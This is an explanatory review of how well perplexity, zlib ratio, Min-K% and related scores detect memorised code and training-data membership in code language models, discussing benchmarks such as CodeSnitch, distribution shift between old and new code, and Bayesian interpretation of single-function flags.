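A match on GitHub is also weak proof that code was in the training data. StarCoder was trained on The Stack, which kept 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code out of more than 102 terabytes, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). A matching file could be one that the curators left out, or one that a programmer uploaded after the model was trained. A search can also miss code that was in the training data, because owners delete repositories and GitHub's search is imperfect. Niu and colleagues therefore treat their count of leaks as a lower bound.

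One StarCoder output was identical to a file on GitHub except for a substituted email address. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses before training, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised the edited copy. If they are right, this output is better evidence of memorisation than an exact match with the GitHub file, because the edited version would have existed only in the training data.

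### Why low perplexity is a poor guide to secrets

Niu and colleagues rejected a plain perplexity ranking for finding private details such as contact information and passwords. Widely copied passages and routine new code also have low perplexity, while a random password from the training data can easily have a higher perplexity than a well-formed function that the model has made up. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, reject the tested model's own perplexity for much the same reason.

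The replacement was blind membership inference, a method that needs no examples of known members. It starts with a guess about which outputs are memorised, then moves outputs into that group one at a time whenever a move makes the two groups more different. Niu and colleagues compared several inputs for the method and got the best results with perplexity, so they still used that measure. The difference was that the starting guess could skip the outputs with the very lowest values.

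The results on three models are below. The shares before filtering follow from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Memorised outputs kept | Other outputs kept | Memorised share before filtering | Memorised share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 89% | 80% | 14% | 16% |
| StarCoder | 78% | 66% | 15% | 17% |
| PolyCoder | 72% | 69% | 19% | 20% |

The method achieves the high recall that Niu and colleagues emphasise by keeping most outputs, memorised or not. High recall does matter in a filter meant to reduce how much people have to read. But for PolyCoder, the method kept memorised outputs only slightly more often than the rest, and a random filter that kept as many outputs would have done almost as well.

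The later steps removed most of the Codex outputs. The filter kept 1,443 of 2,560, and a GitHub search narrowed these to 124 with between 1 and 100 matches, on the reasoning that private information rarely appears in many places. Human readers judged 43 of the 124 to be leaks. The search favours text with few copies, whereas low perplexity favours text with many, another reason a ranking full of licences would have been little use here.

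### Real and invented secrets, token by token

The probabilities of individual tokens are more informative than their average. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 311 real secrets, such as access keys for online services, with 311 invented ones, all generated by StarCoder2-15B. A secret counted as real if the service accepted it, or if a GitHub search found it and it was not just a usage example.

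The real secrets usually began with a few improbable tokens, after which the probabilities rose quickly and stayed high. By the tenth token, all 100 real Google keys had probabilities above 0.9, while those of the invented keys remained scattered. The most likely token also led the second most likely by a wider margin in real secrets. Nie and colleagues suggest that the probabilities rise once the characters so far match a sequence the model has memorised.

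Min-K% probability could miss this pattern. In an invented example, a memorised secret and a made-up one each have 15 tokens, three of them with a probability of 0.05. The other 12 have a probability of 0.95 in the memorised secret and 0.5 in the made-up one. Loss separates the two clearly, at 0.64 for the memorised secret and 1.15 for the made-up one. Min-20% probability uses only the three least likely tokens, so it gives both a score of −3.0. Nie and colleagues did not test Min-K%, and probabilities in real secrets will be less regular, but the evidence of memorisation seems to lie mainly in the tokens that Min-K% discards.

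A simple classifier was trained on each token's position, the average probability so far, the token's probability lead over the runner-up and the randomness of the string. On StarCoder2-15B, which supplied the training examples, it identified tokens of real secrets with 90% precision and 95% recall. On DeepSeek-Coder, recall was 93% but precision fell to 47%, mainly because of a dummy key ending in "EXAMPLE". DeepSeek-Coder had memorised the key, but flagging it counted as a false positive because it was not a real secret.

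Memorised secrets are easier for any such method to find than most memorised code. General knowledge of programming doesn't help a model predict a random string, so high probabilities late in the string are hard to explain without memorisation. In most code, high probabilities can also come from that general knowledge.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the CodeParrot ranking on a code model from 2025 or 2026. The results above come from models released between 2021 and 2024, and CodeParrot was weak even for its time. It solved 3.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, at the first attempt. A stronger model's own new code is probably more predictable to it, which would make that code harder to tell apart from memorised code by perplexity, but this is an untested guess.

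The closest recent experiment is not specific to code. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages from its training data. They generated 20 continuations for each passage and checked whether a score ranked the true one first. Plain likelihood, which ranks continuations in the same way as perplexity, succeeded for 39% to 51% of the passages, depending on how the model sampled its text. Most other scores did about as well. Min-K% probability brought small but consistent gains, while Min-K%++ and the lowercase ratio did worse. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the choice of score has limited potential to improve the results. Their test compares continuations of the same passage, so it avoids the problem of licences crowding out everything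 else.

Researchers who have the original code can compare the text directly instead of using the scores. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from a specification, measures the percentage of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occur in the original repository. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 of the 186 tasks. A detailed specification could produce some overlap without memorisation, but eight other models never exceeded 50% on the same tasks.

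## Can the measures tell whether a given function was in the training data?

A developer who suspects that a model was trained on her code starts with a function rather than with the model's output. The measures must distinguish her function from functions the model never saw, many of which are just as ordinary. In most published tests on code, they do this only a little better than guessing. Each test also needs functions that researchers already know were or weren't in the training data, and they have few good ways to find this out.

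### Sorting functions by date

The easiest way to test this is by date, since a model can't have trained on code written after its training data was collected. Cao and colleagues gathered standalone Python functions from 2018 to 2023 and drew 384 from each year, averaging about 16 lines. Code up to March 2022 came from The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code. Later code came from GitHub repositories with more than 50 stars, the site's measure of popularity. The researchers also included functions from two benchmarks, HumanEval and CoderEval, and five altered versions of the 2021 sample, with changes such as renamed variables or rewritten loops.

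They then calculated six scores: perplexity, the perplexity of the lowercased code, the zlib ratio, and Min-K% probability with K set to 5, 10 and 20. The results they show are for StarCoder, whose training data ends in March 2022. Mean perplexity was lowest for the functions from 2023 (3.37) and highest for CoderEval (5.17), both of which are newer than the training data. If perplexity tracked membership, it should have been lowest for the functions from 2018 to 2021. Lowercased perplexity was also lowest for the 2023 functions (4.06) and highest for CoderEval (6.41), and the 2023 functions stood out in the same direction on all six scores. Cao and colleagues conclude that the scores can hardly distinguish seen code from unseen code.

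The 2023 functions seem to have been easier for StarCoder, although they were slightly more complex by standard measures. When Cao and colleagues removed the last statement of each function and asked the model to fill it in, its first attempt was right for 34.1% of the 2023 functions and for 29.4% to 30.7% of those from 2018 to 2021. Cao and colleagues suspect that AI assistants helped write the 2023 functions, because such code should look natural to a similar model. They think copying between programmers is a less likely cause, since programmers have always copied code and the earlier years show no similar change. The way they collected the code may also explain the difference, because only the newer functions had to come from repositories with more than 50 stars, and popular projects may contain tidier, more conventional code. The study can't separate these explanations.

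It also has no AUC, because it compares groups rather than individual functions. A score can still help separate members from non-members when the two groups have similar means. Suppose five members have perplexities of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and five non-members all have a perplexity of 4. Both means are 4, but the member has the lower perplexity in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.8.

The labels are a bigger problem, because Cao and colleagues count a function as seen if it is older than the model's cutoff, without checking that it was in the training data. StarCoder's training data came from the first version of The Stack, but the older functions came from the second, so some may be missing from that data. The 2022 sample covers dates on both sides of the cutoff. A function committed in 2023 counts as unseen, but it may be a copy of an older one. Cao and colleagues found little similarity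 between the groups on average, but the average could easily be low even if some functions were copies.

*Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) gives the missing AUC for StarCoder. The paper is mainly about a method called CodeMI, but it also tests perplexity alone on individual pieces of Python code. The members came from The Stack, and the non-members from GitHub repositories created in 2023 or later with at least 20 stars. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.388, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers labelled the half with the lowest perplexity as members, they were right 40.7% of the time.

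An AUC that low can be a sign of a reversed score, but here the same procedure gave results above 0.5 on three other models:

| Model | Source of members | Source of non-members | AUC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | One half of a Python dataset | The other half | 0.776 |
| CodeGPT | The same dataset | GitHub, 2023 or later | 0.717 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | CodeSearchNet | GitHub, 2023 or later | 0.661 |
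| StarCoder, 15.5 billion parameters | The Stack | GitHub, 2023 or later | 0.388 |

The LSTM result is the least confounded, because members and non-members came from the same dataset, but it is also the least relevant to modern models. The LSTM trained on its files up to 20 times and predicted 70.7% of tokens correctly on them, against 54.0% on new files. The loss attack of Yeom and colleagues depends on this kind of overfitting. CodeGPT trained on its files five times and had a gap of less than three percentage points. Large code models usually see each file only once or a few times, which leaves a much smaller gap to exploit.

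StarCoder's result fits what Cao and colleagues found and may have the same causes, since its non-members were also recent and fairly popular code. Flipping the score would not repair the test, because a developer testing her own function cannot know in advance whether to flip it. Flipping would give an AUC of 0.612 on StarCoder but 0.339 on CodeGen, with non-members from the same pool.

### CodeSnitch

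Li and colleagues built CodeSnitch, a benchmark with better evidence for its labels. It contains 9,600 functions, with 1,600 members and 1,600 non-members each for Python, Java and C++. The members come from The Stack and from the training corpus of the DeepSeek-Coder models, so there is documentary evidence that certain models trained on them.

For the non-members, Li and colleagues used GitHub repositories with more than 10,000 stars, created after 1 January 2024, when all the models in the study had already been released. They listed programming interfaces that first appeared in this new code and extracted functions that call them. They also took functions from other commits made after the same date. Sorting by date alone can miss old functions pasted into new projects, but a function that calls a brand-new library is unlikely to be one of these. However, the non-members also contain names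 that were too new to be in any of the models' training data. They may therefore look unfamiliar just because they are recent, a problem discussed in the next section.

Li and colleagues kept only functions that parse correctly and don't rely on outside classes. They removed functions with matching signatures, then searched for near-duplicates between members and non-members and found none. But they searched only the benchmark, so a non-member could still have a near-duplicate in the terabytes of code that a model trained on.

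The evidence that functions labelled as members were in the training data is also stronger for some models than for others. Li and colleagues used the same members for eight models from three families. The StarCoder family, which here includes the small SantaCoder, is documented as trained on The Stack, and the DeepSeek-Coder family on the DeepSeek corpus. That does not establish what other families were trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no public document shows that the CodeLlama models were trained on either source.

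The AUCs for Python were as follows:

| Model | Perplexity | zlib ratio | Min-30% | Min-30%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 0.594 | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.583 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.596 | 0.573 | 0.591 | 0.589 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.604 | 0.601 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.650 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.610 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.653 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.570 | 0.564 |
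| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.593 | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.634 | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.618 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.608 | 0.595 |

With samples of this size, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.01, so chance alone could not explain why the results are better than guessing. They are still weak, since perplexity, the best of the four scores, averages only 0.612.

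The choice among these scores makes little difference. On every model, Min-30% came within 0.005 of perplexity. The zlib ratio was worse than perplexity on all eight models, so the correction that helped remove repetitive junk from GPT-2's output did not help with these Python functions. Dropping K from 30 to 20 lowered the average to 0.604 for Min-K% and to 0.569 for Min-K%++. A more elaborate method that puts other unseen code in front of the function did much better, and a later section examines why.

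Perplexity separated members from non-members best on the two CodeLlama models, for which there is the weakest evidence that the supposed members were in the training data. CodeLlama was trained on public GitHub code, so it may well have seen many of these functions. But the scores could also differ because the older functions are easier for any model to predict, whether or not it was trained on them.

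### Model size, language and length

Within each family, the larger models had higher AUCs. The increase was clearest in DeepSeek-Coder, where the AUC for perplexity rose from 0.568 to 0.593 and then 0.634 as the model grew from 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more of their training data, which agrees with the prompting experiments on memorisation. The other increases are small, with a difference of only 0.003 between the two CodeLlama models. Family also mattered more than size, since CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters scored higher than DeepSeek-Coder with 33 billion. These results are not enough to assume that the scores work well on today's much larger models.

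The rise may have a second cause. A larger model is better at predicting established Python, but neither a large nor a small model has learned anything about a library that didn't exist when it was trained. That alone could widen the gap between old members and new non-members. Li and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

Results for other languages come from StarCoder2 7B:

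| Score | C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| zlib ratio | 0.545 | 0.588 | 0.671 |
| Min-30% | 0.532 | 0.604 | 0.664 |
| Min-30%++ | 0.540 | 0.601 | 0.630 |

The scores are close to useless in C++. They work better in Java than in Python, and the zlib ratio, which trailed in Python, performs best in Java. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to syntax and verbosity. That may be right, but each language also has its own sample of members and non-members from different projects, and a difference between those samples could produce the same pattern. The zlib ratio's lead in Java is especially hard to interpret because the Java members may simply have been longer than the non-members.

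Li and colleagues divided the functions into five length bands, from 100–200 tokens to 500–600 tokens, and tested each band separately on StarCoder2 7B. Perplexity had an AUC of only 0.536 in the shortest band and 0.615 in the next. One would expect some improvement, since a short function offers few tokens to average and one odd name can dominate the score. But further length didn't reliably help. The AUC of Min-K%++ fell from 0.635 in the second band to 0.588 in the third, and results on CodeLlama 13B were similarly uneven. In prose, by contrast, detection usually keeps improving as passages get longer.

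The weak result for the shortest band matters in practice because many functions are short. The average function in Cao and colleagues' sample is 16 lines long, which would probably put it in that band, and one-line helpers like `add` are well below it.

### The same result with whole files

The measures might work better on complete files, which give them much more text to score. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this in five languages (Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust). The members came from a subset of The Stack v2, which the StarCoder2 models trained on. The non-members came from The Heap, whose makers had removed exact and near-duplicates of anything in The Stack v2. This is stronger evidence of both membership and non-membership than CodeSnitch has, because the non-members were compared with the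 training collection itself and the organisers did not have to rely on dates.

On StarCoder2 3B, loss had an AUC of 0.594 and Min-K% probability had 0.597. CodeSnitch reports an AUC of 0.596 for perplexity on the same model. The two tests are so different that this close match is partly luck, but it suggests that a value near 0.6 is not specific to one dataset. The organisers also held back a second model, Mellum, until the final evaluation, where the two baselines and two other methods scored between 0.568 and 0.613.

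The way the competition filtered its files may have lowered the figures. Katzy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell members from non-members by the words they contain, and kept only the files it misclassified. This prevents a method from winning by recognising keywords. But the remaining members use words typical of non-members, and vice versa, which could put any score that responds to vocabulary at a disadvantage. The AUC might be higher on an unfiltered sample, but it would be harder to tell how much of it came from membership.

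### What a flag on one function is worth

An AUC describes a whole set of functions, but the developer wants to know how likely it is that her function, which has a low perplexity, was in the training data. That probability depends on the true positive rate at a strict threshold and on the probability before the test.

At 5% false positives, perplexity caught an average of 10.6% of the Python members in CodeSnitch. In a set of 1,600 members and 1,600 non-members, the test would therefore flag about 170 members and 80 non-members, and would miss about 1,430 members. A flag is 10.6 / 5 = 2.1 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. By Bayes' rule,

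odds after a flag = odds before × 2.1

where the odds are the probability that the function is a member divided by the probability that it isn't.

Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the function was in the training data. Among 1,000 such functions, 100 would be members, and the test would flag about 11 of them, along with 45 of the 900 non-members. About 11 of the 56 flagged functions would be members. A flag therefore raises the probability from 10% to about 19%.

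The absence of a flag is even less informative. It occurs for 89.4% of members and 95% of non-members, so it multiplies the odds of membership by 0.94.

| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 89% |
| 50% | 68% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 9% |
| 4.8% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.9% |

In every row, the result depends far more on the probability before the test than on the test itself, so a tester needs a basis for that figure. Some direct evidence exists for benchmark problems. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data for samples from 83 software engineering benchmarks. A program compared about 1.7 trillion pairs and picked out 6,643 likely duplicates, which eight annotators then checked by hand. On average, 4.8% of the samples in Python benchmarks had a confirmed duplicate in the training data,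 compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. If nothing else is known about a Python benchmark sample, a flag would raise the probability that it was in the training data from about 5% to about 10%.

Averages hide large differences between benchmarks, however. The share was 10.8% for APPS, a collection of programming problems, and 100% for QuixBugs, a set of small programs with bugs to repair. The benchmark a problem comes from is therefore better evidence of whether the model was trained on it than the problem's perplexity is. Similarly, a developer can learn more from the history of her own code than from its perplexity. The probability that the code was in the training data may be high before she calculates any measure if her repository was public and popular for years before the model's cutoff and had a licence that the model's makers accepted. If the code never left a private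 server, the probability is very low, and a flag should barely raise her estimate.

Raising the probability that a function was in the training data from 10% to 95% requires multiplying the odds by 171. To do this, perplexity would have to catch the same 10.6% of members while wrongly flagging only one of the 1,600 non-members instead of 80. Even a test that caught every member at a 5% false positive rate would multiply the odds by only 20, which raises 10% to 69% and 1% to 17%. A convincing verdict on one function therefore requires a much lower false positive rate, and measuring such a rate takes many more known non-members than CodeSnitch has. Katzy and colleagues similarly conclude that people who want to pick out files a model almost certainly saw would have to keep only a small fraction of the files that the score marks as members.

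The other scores gave similar results. At a 5% false positive rate, the zlib ratio flagged 9.5% of members, Min-30% flagged 10.3% and Min-30%++ flagged 11.5%, so a flag from one of them multiplies the odds that a function was in the training data by between 1.9 and 2.3. Min-20%++ did best at this false positive rate, with 11.6%, although it had the lowest AUC and perplexity had the highest.

When perplexity has already flagged a function, a second flag from Min-30% adds little evidence, because both scores are averages over the same token probabilities. A function that perplexity wrongly flags because it is simple will probably have a high Min-30% score for the same reason. If each flag alone doubled the odds that a function was in the training data, the two together would quadruple them only if the scores' errors were independent.

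The factor of 2.1 is an average over eight models and very different kinds of functions. A flag on a routine function is presumably weaker evidence than average, because perplexity produces many false positives on simple text (*LLM Dataset Inference*, 2024). A flag on a long function full of unusual names and constants should be stronger evidence. CodeSnitch doesn't report results by how ordinary the code is, so nobody can quantify the difference yet.

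### Choosing the threshold

The calculation assumes that the tester knows where the 5% threshold lies. Li and colleagues could find it because they had labels for all their functions. An outsider has to use a threshold from somewhere else, which may not fit.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *SrDetection* how badly the measures can perform in a controlled experiment. They continued training two general models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about half of a filtered set of APPS problems, mixed with ordinary text. The other half served as non-members, so there is no doubt about which samples the models saw in the added training. They then applied the scores with thresholds fixed in advance.

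| Score | Accuracy on both models, after one to five passes |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 50.3% to 50.9% |
| zlib ratio | 50.2% to 50.3% |
| Min-K% probability | 50.4% to 52.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The other figures in the paper indicate that nearly every sample fell on the same side of the thresholds. For Qwen2.5 after one pass, the perplexity threshold was 21.7. A leaked solution that the paper examines closely had a perplexity of 1.7, and a version with different names had 2.3, so that threshold could not separate them.

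Perplexity still carried information about whether a sample had been in the training data. Li, Fan and colleagues classified about 90% of samples correctly on Qwen2.5, after five passes over a small training set, when they compared each sample's perplexity with those of ten reworded versions of the same code instead of with a fixed threshold. A score can therefore contain usable information even when the verdicts based on it are worthless. However, such training leaves a much stronger trace than ordinary pretraining does, so this result is weak evidence of how well any score would work on a commercial model.

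AUC does not reflect this problem, because it is calculated without choosing a threshold. A score with a reported AUC of 0.6 can still perform at chance for someone who has no labels with which to set one. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) name the choice of threshold as a key difficulty for all methods of this type. They report that an earlier attempt to find leaked benchmark problems by perplexity was only around 40% to 50% accurate.

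The comparison code has to resemble the function under test. For example, a StarCoder threshold that flags 5% of older, less predictable unseen code would probably flag far more than 5% of the 2023 functions of Cao and colleagues.

### An attempt to use the score on student code

Despite these weaknesses, some researchers want to apply the scores to single pieces of code. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (Maity, Belbachir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a dashboard for teachers that flags parts of a student's Python homework by their Min-K% probability. A flag is meant to suggest that the student relied on a language model.

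They first tested the score on answers from Stack Overflow, a programming help website, which they assumed were in the training data of every model tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The non-members were altered versions of the same answers. In 40% of cases the alteration added redundant code and deliberately broke the logic, and in another 25% it rewrote the Python in the style of another language. A model may well assign low probability to broken or hybrid code whether or not it was trained on the original, so the test partly measures whether the code is normal Python. Even with this advantage, the AUC was 0.566 on GPT-5 and 0.535 to 0.654 on the other commercial models.

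Maity and colleagues tested the score on code from five student groups in a data science contest, who had shared their chat logs so that the researchers could see which code came from a language model. The AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64, and at a 5% false positive rate the score caught 6% to 8% of the model-written segments. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a segment was model-written by 1.25 to 1.65. If a teacher thought there was a 50% chance that a segment came from a model, a flag would raise that to between 56% and 62%.

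The trial also used Min-K% probability for a different purpose. The measure is meant to detect code that a model was trained on, but the teacher wants to know whether a model wrote the code. Code that a model has generated tends to have high probabilities under that model even if it is entirely new. Maity and colleagues accept that a student who copied a well-known Stack Overflow answer by hand might be flagged without having used a model.

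Their conclusion that the method can "reliably identify patterns of AI assistance" is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The share of flagged segments that came from a model was 90% in one group and 23% in another, yet the AUC was slightly higher in the second group (0.629 against 0.594). The share was most likely higher in the first group because that group had used a model for much more of its code, so almost any way of picking segments would have been right most of the time.

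## Do the scores reflect membership or other differences between the samples?

Most of the AUCs in the previous section come from tests in which the members date from before a model's training cutoff and the non-members usually date from after it, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to training. Newer functions call newer libraries. Code from popular repositories may be tidier, which would lower its loss on any model. Longer functions get lower zlib ratios. A score that responds to such differences, known as distribution shift, can separate the two groups even if the model has memorised nothing.

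A simple formula shows why this is hard to untangle. Suppose the losses in each group follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread, and the non-members' average loss is d standard deviations higher than the members'. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

d = effect of training + difference between the samples

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A tester can work out d from the AUC, but can't tell how much of it comes from training.

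The same small training effect is compatible with published AUCs both above and below 0.5. Suppose, using invented effect sizes, that training lowers the loss of members by 0.1 standard deviations. With perfectly matched samples, the AUC is 0.53. If the non-members are also 0.3 standard deviations harder to predict for some other reason, the AUC rises to 0.61, which is perplexity's average on CodeSnitch. If they are instead 0.5 standard deviations easier to predict, it falls to 0.39, which is perplexity's AUC on StarCoder when the non-members were fairly popular code from 2023 or later.

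### The same members against newer non-members

Li and colleagues tested how much the date matters. They took 600 members from CodeSnitch and paired them with 600 non-members from each of three periods: the original benchmark (code from after 1 January 2024), late 2025, and January to July 2026. They used the same selection rules each time and ran the same eight models. These are the average AUCs:

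| Non-members | Perplexity | zlib ratio | Min-20% | Min-30% | Min-20%++ | Min-30%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.571 | 0.581 | 0.585 |
| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.587 | 0.601 | 0.613 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
| 2026 | 0.738 | 0.649 | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.754 | 0.756 |

The models and the members did not change, so the effect of training on the members' scores can't have changed. Yet the AUC of perplexity rose by 0.16. With 600 functions in each sample, an AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.017, so chance can't plausibly explain the rise. By the formula above, d went from 0.28 to 0.47 and then to 0.90, so the difference between the samples grew by about 0.62 standard deviations, more than twice the original difference.

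Copied code could hardly explain the rise in AUC from 0.578 to 0.738. Some of the original non-members may be copies of older code that the models trained on, which would have lowered the original AUC. But if a copy scores like a member, it contributes an AUC of 0.5, so about two thirds of the original non-members would have to be copies to lower the AUC that much.

Li and colleagues suggest instead that newer code contains interfaces, names and usage patterns that differ from those in the models' training data. Results from the methods that compare two scores support this. The reference score, which subtracts a smaller model's loss, fell from 0.590 to 0.542. A method that compares a function with slightly edited versions of itself changed little, from 0.574 to 0.564. A library from 2026 raises the small model's loss about as much as the large one's, so subtraction removes most of its effect.

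The period the non-members came from also changed which method looked best. ReCaLL, which puts other unseen code in front of the function, scored 0.786 on the original non-members, against 0.585 for Min-30%++. On the 2026 set it trailed Min-30%++, at 0.730 against 0.756. With the same models and members, a researcher could have reported that Min-K%++ works well on code and beats the alternatives if the non-members were from 2026, but would have reported that it barely works if they were older.

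A threshold set on one sample can also wrongly flag more code in another. Suppose a tester sets a perplexity threshold that flags 5% of the 2026 non-members, then applies it to private code that resembles the original non-members. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would wrongly flag about 15% of that code.

None of this shows how much of the original AUC came from training. The original non-members are also newer than every member, and Li and colleagues accept that their design may add signals of novelty to signals of membership. A sample difference less than half as large as the one between the original set and the 2026 set would account for the whole original result. It is therefore possible, but not established, that perplexity detected no membership at all on CodeSnitch.

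The CodeLlama results also suggest that the scores reflect other differences between the samples. Perplexity did best on the two CodeLlama models, the only models with no documented link to the sources of the members. If they did not train on that code, their AUC of about 0.65 would come entirely from distribution shift, which could also explain the lower AUCs for the StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder models. This is an inference, because CodeLlama may have been trained on the same code from elsewhere on GitHub. Testing a model known to have trained on neither group would settle the question, because any AUC above 0.5 would have to come from differences between the samples.

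### Newer code can also look more familiar

Cao and colleagues found the opposite pattern. StarCoder's average perplexity was lowest on functions from 2023, after its cutoff. For its newer code, CodeSnitch favours functions that call new interfaces, whereas Cao and colleagues did not require theirs to contain anything new.

New libraries and names probably make recent code harder to predict, while the use of AI assistants to write it may make it easier. Machine-written code is presumably at least as common in 2026 as in 2023, so the choice of functions with new interfaces seems to have had the larger effect in CodeSnitch. Nobody has measured the two effects separately.

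No fixed adjustment for date will suit every test, because the sign of the correction depends on how the tester collected the newer code. Within a single dataset, the effect of date on the score can also oppose the effect of membership. *CodeReviewQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about code reviews, uses both perplexity and the accuracy of five-token predictions to detect contamination. It suggests that newer reviews may have a higher perplexity because they differ from older text, while the model has memorised more of them because they came late in its training. If so, perplexity would rank the memorised reviews as less likely to be members.

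### Classifiers that never use the model

A direct way to detect distribution shift is to try to separate members from non-members without the model. If a program can do this from the text alone, a high AUC for perplexity on the same samples is weak evidence that perplexity detects membership. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried this on eight published test sets of text and captioned images. On all eight, their "blind" methods beat the best reported result for methods that use the model. Six of the test sets are shown below.

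| Test set | What the blind method used | Measure | Best with the model | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | Vocabulary, including years | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books (BookMIA) | Vocabulary | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Research papers, all years against one month | Years in citations | True positives at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, one month against the next | Rare words | True positives at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
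| Project Gutenberg books | Short character and word sequences | True positives at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Short character sequences | True positives at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K% probability on the WikiMIA dataset. Its members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017, and its non-members are from 2023 or later. Das and colleagues wrote a rule that finds every date in a passage and labels the passage a member if the latest date is before 2023. That rule alone identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, more than Min-K%++, the best previous method.

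The Gutenberg set shows how hard it is to match samples by hand. Its makers restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the website had added the non-members later, after changing the standard text at the front of each book. For example, the ending of links to the web version had changed from `.htm` to `.html`. Even on the text of the books alone, the blind method identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

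The captions had a subtler problem. Their makers selected members and non-members that were hard to tell apart on average, but used machine translation to produce the non-members' English captions. The translation model almost never output certain characters, such as Russian letters, so a caption with one was probably a member. Few captions had them, so they hardly affect an average, but they matter a great deal at a strict false positive rate.

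Code has plenty of similar giveaways. Copyright notices contain years, Python's `:=` operator did not exist before version 3.8, and import lines name libraries with known release dates. CodeSnitch even supplies a blind method of its own, in the list of new interfaces used to select its non-members. A program that looks up that list would identify the functions that call one as non-members without running a model, apart from chance matches with older names. If it guesses at random on everything else,

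AUC = 0.5 + (share of non-members that call a listed interface) / 2

The lookup would beat perplexity's average of 0.612 if at least 23% of the non-members call a listed interface. Li and colleagues don't report that percentage or a blind baseline for the benchmark.

A blind classifier is an imperfect baseline. It learns from labelled examples of the same set it is tested on, whereas perplexity uses no labels. *SoK* points out that when the blind classifier is nearly perfect, no method can beat it, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the model memorised nothing. A blind result near 0.5 doesn't rule out differences between the samples either, since a better classifier might find one that word counts miss.

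### What a sound test requires

The surest remedy is for developers to set aside a random part of the data before training and train the model on the rest, so that the two parts differ only by chance. The Pile, a public collection of text and code, comes with such a split, and several open models were trained only on its training part.

*SoK* used it to test Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia, web pages, medical and scientific papers, mathematics problems and a technology forum. Each source provided 500 members and 500 non-members.

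| Score | Lowest AUC of the six sources | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.484 | 0.525 |
| zlib ratio | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| Min-K% probability | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.491 | 0.529 |

Min-K% probability scored 0.515 on randomly split Wikipedia passages, whereas Shi and colleagues had reported 0.74 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-30B. The comparison isn't exact because the models also differ in size, but most of the method's success on WikiMIA seems to have come from the difference in dates between members and non-members.

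The scores do respond to training when a passage is repeated often enough. Another experiment in *SoK* used a model whose developers had planted artificial passages in its training data, and compared them with non-members from the same text generator. For passages that occurred 10 times, loss and Min-K% probability both had an AUC of 0.509. After 1,000 repetitions, loss reached 0.592 and Min-K% probability 0.626. A near-random result on ordinary text therefore means that the effect of training is usually too small to detect with these scores.

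The Pile also contains code from GitHub, but *SoK* left it out of the comparison. The random split itself was fine, since a classifier based on word counts could not tell the two parts apart. The trouble was copying. *SoK* cites an overlap of up to 76.9% in short sequences between the two parts of the GitHub data, a figure from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Many of the "unseen" files were thus largely familiar to the model. Researchers had tried to fix this by removing the non-members that overlapped most with the training data, which created a new difference:

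| Non-members removed | Word-count AUC, GitHub | Word-count AUC, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.497 |
| More than 80% overlap in 13-token sequences | 0.679 | 0.516 |
| More than 20% overlap in 7-token sequences | 0.860 | 0.580 |

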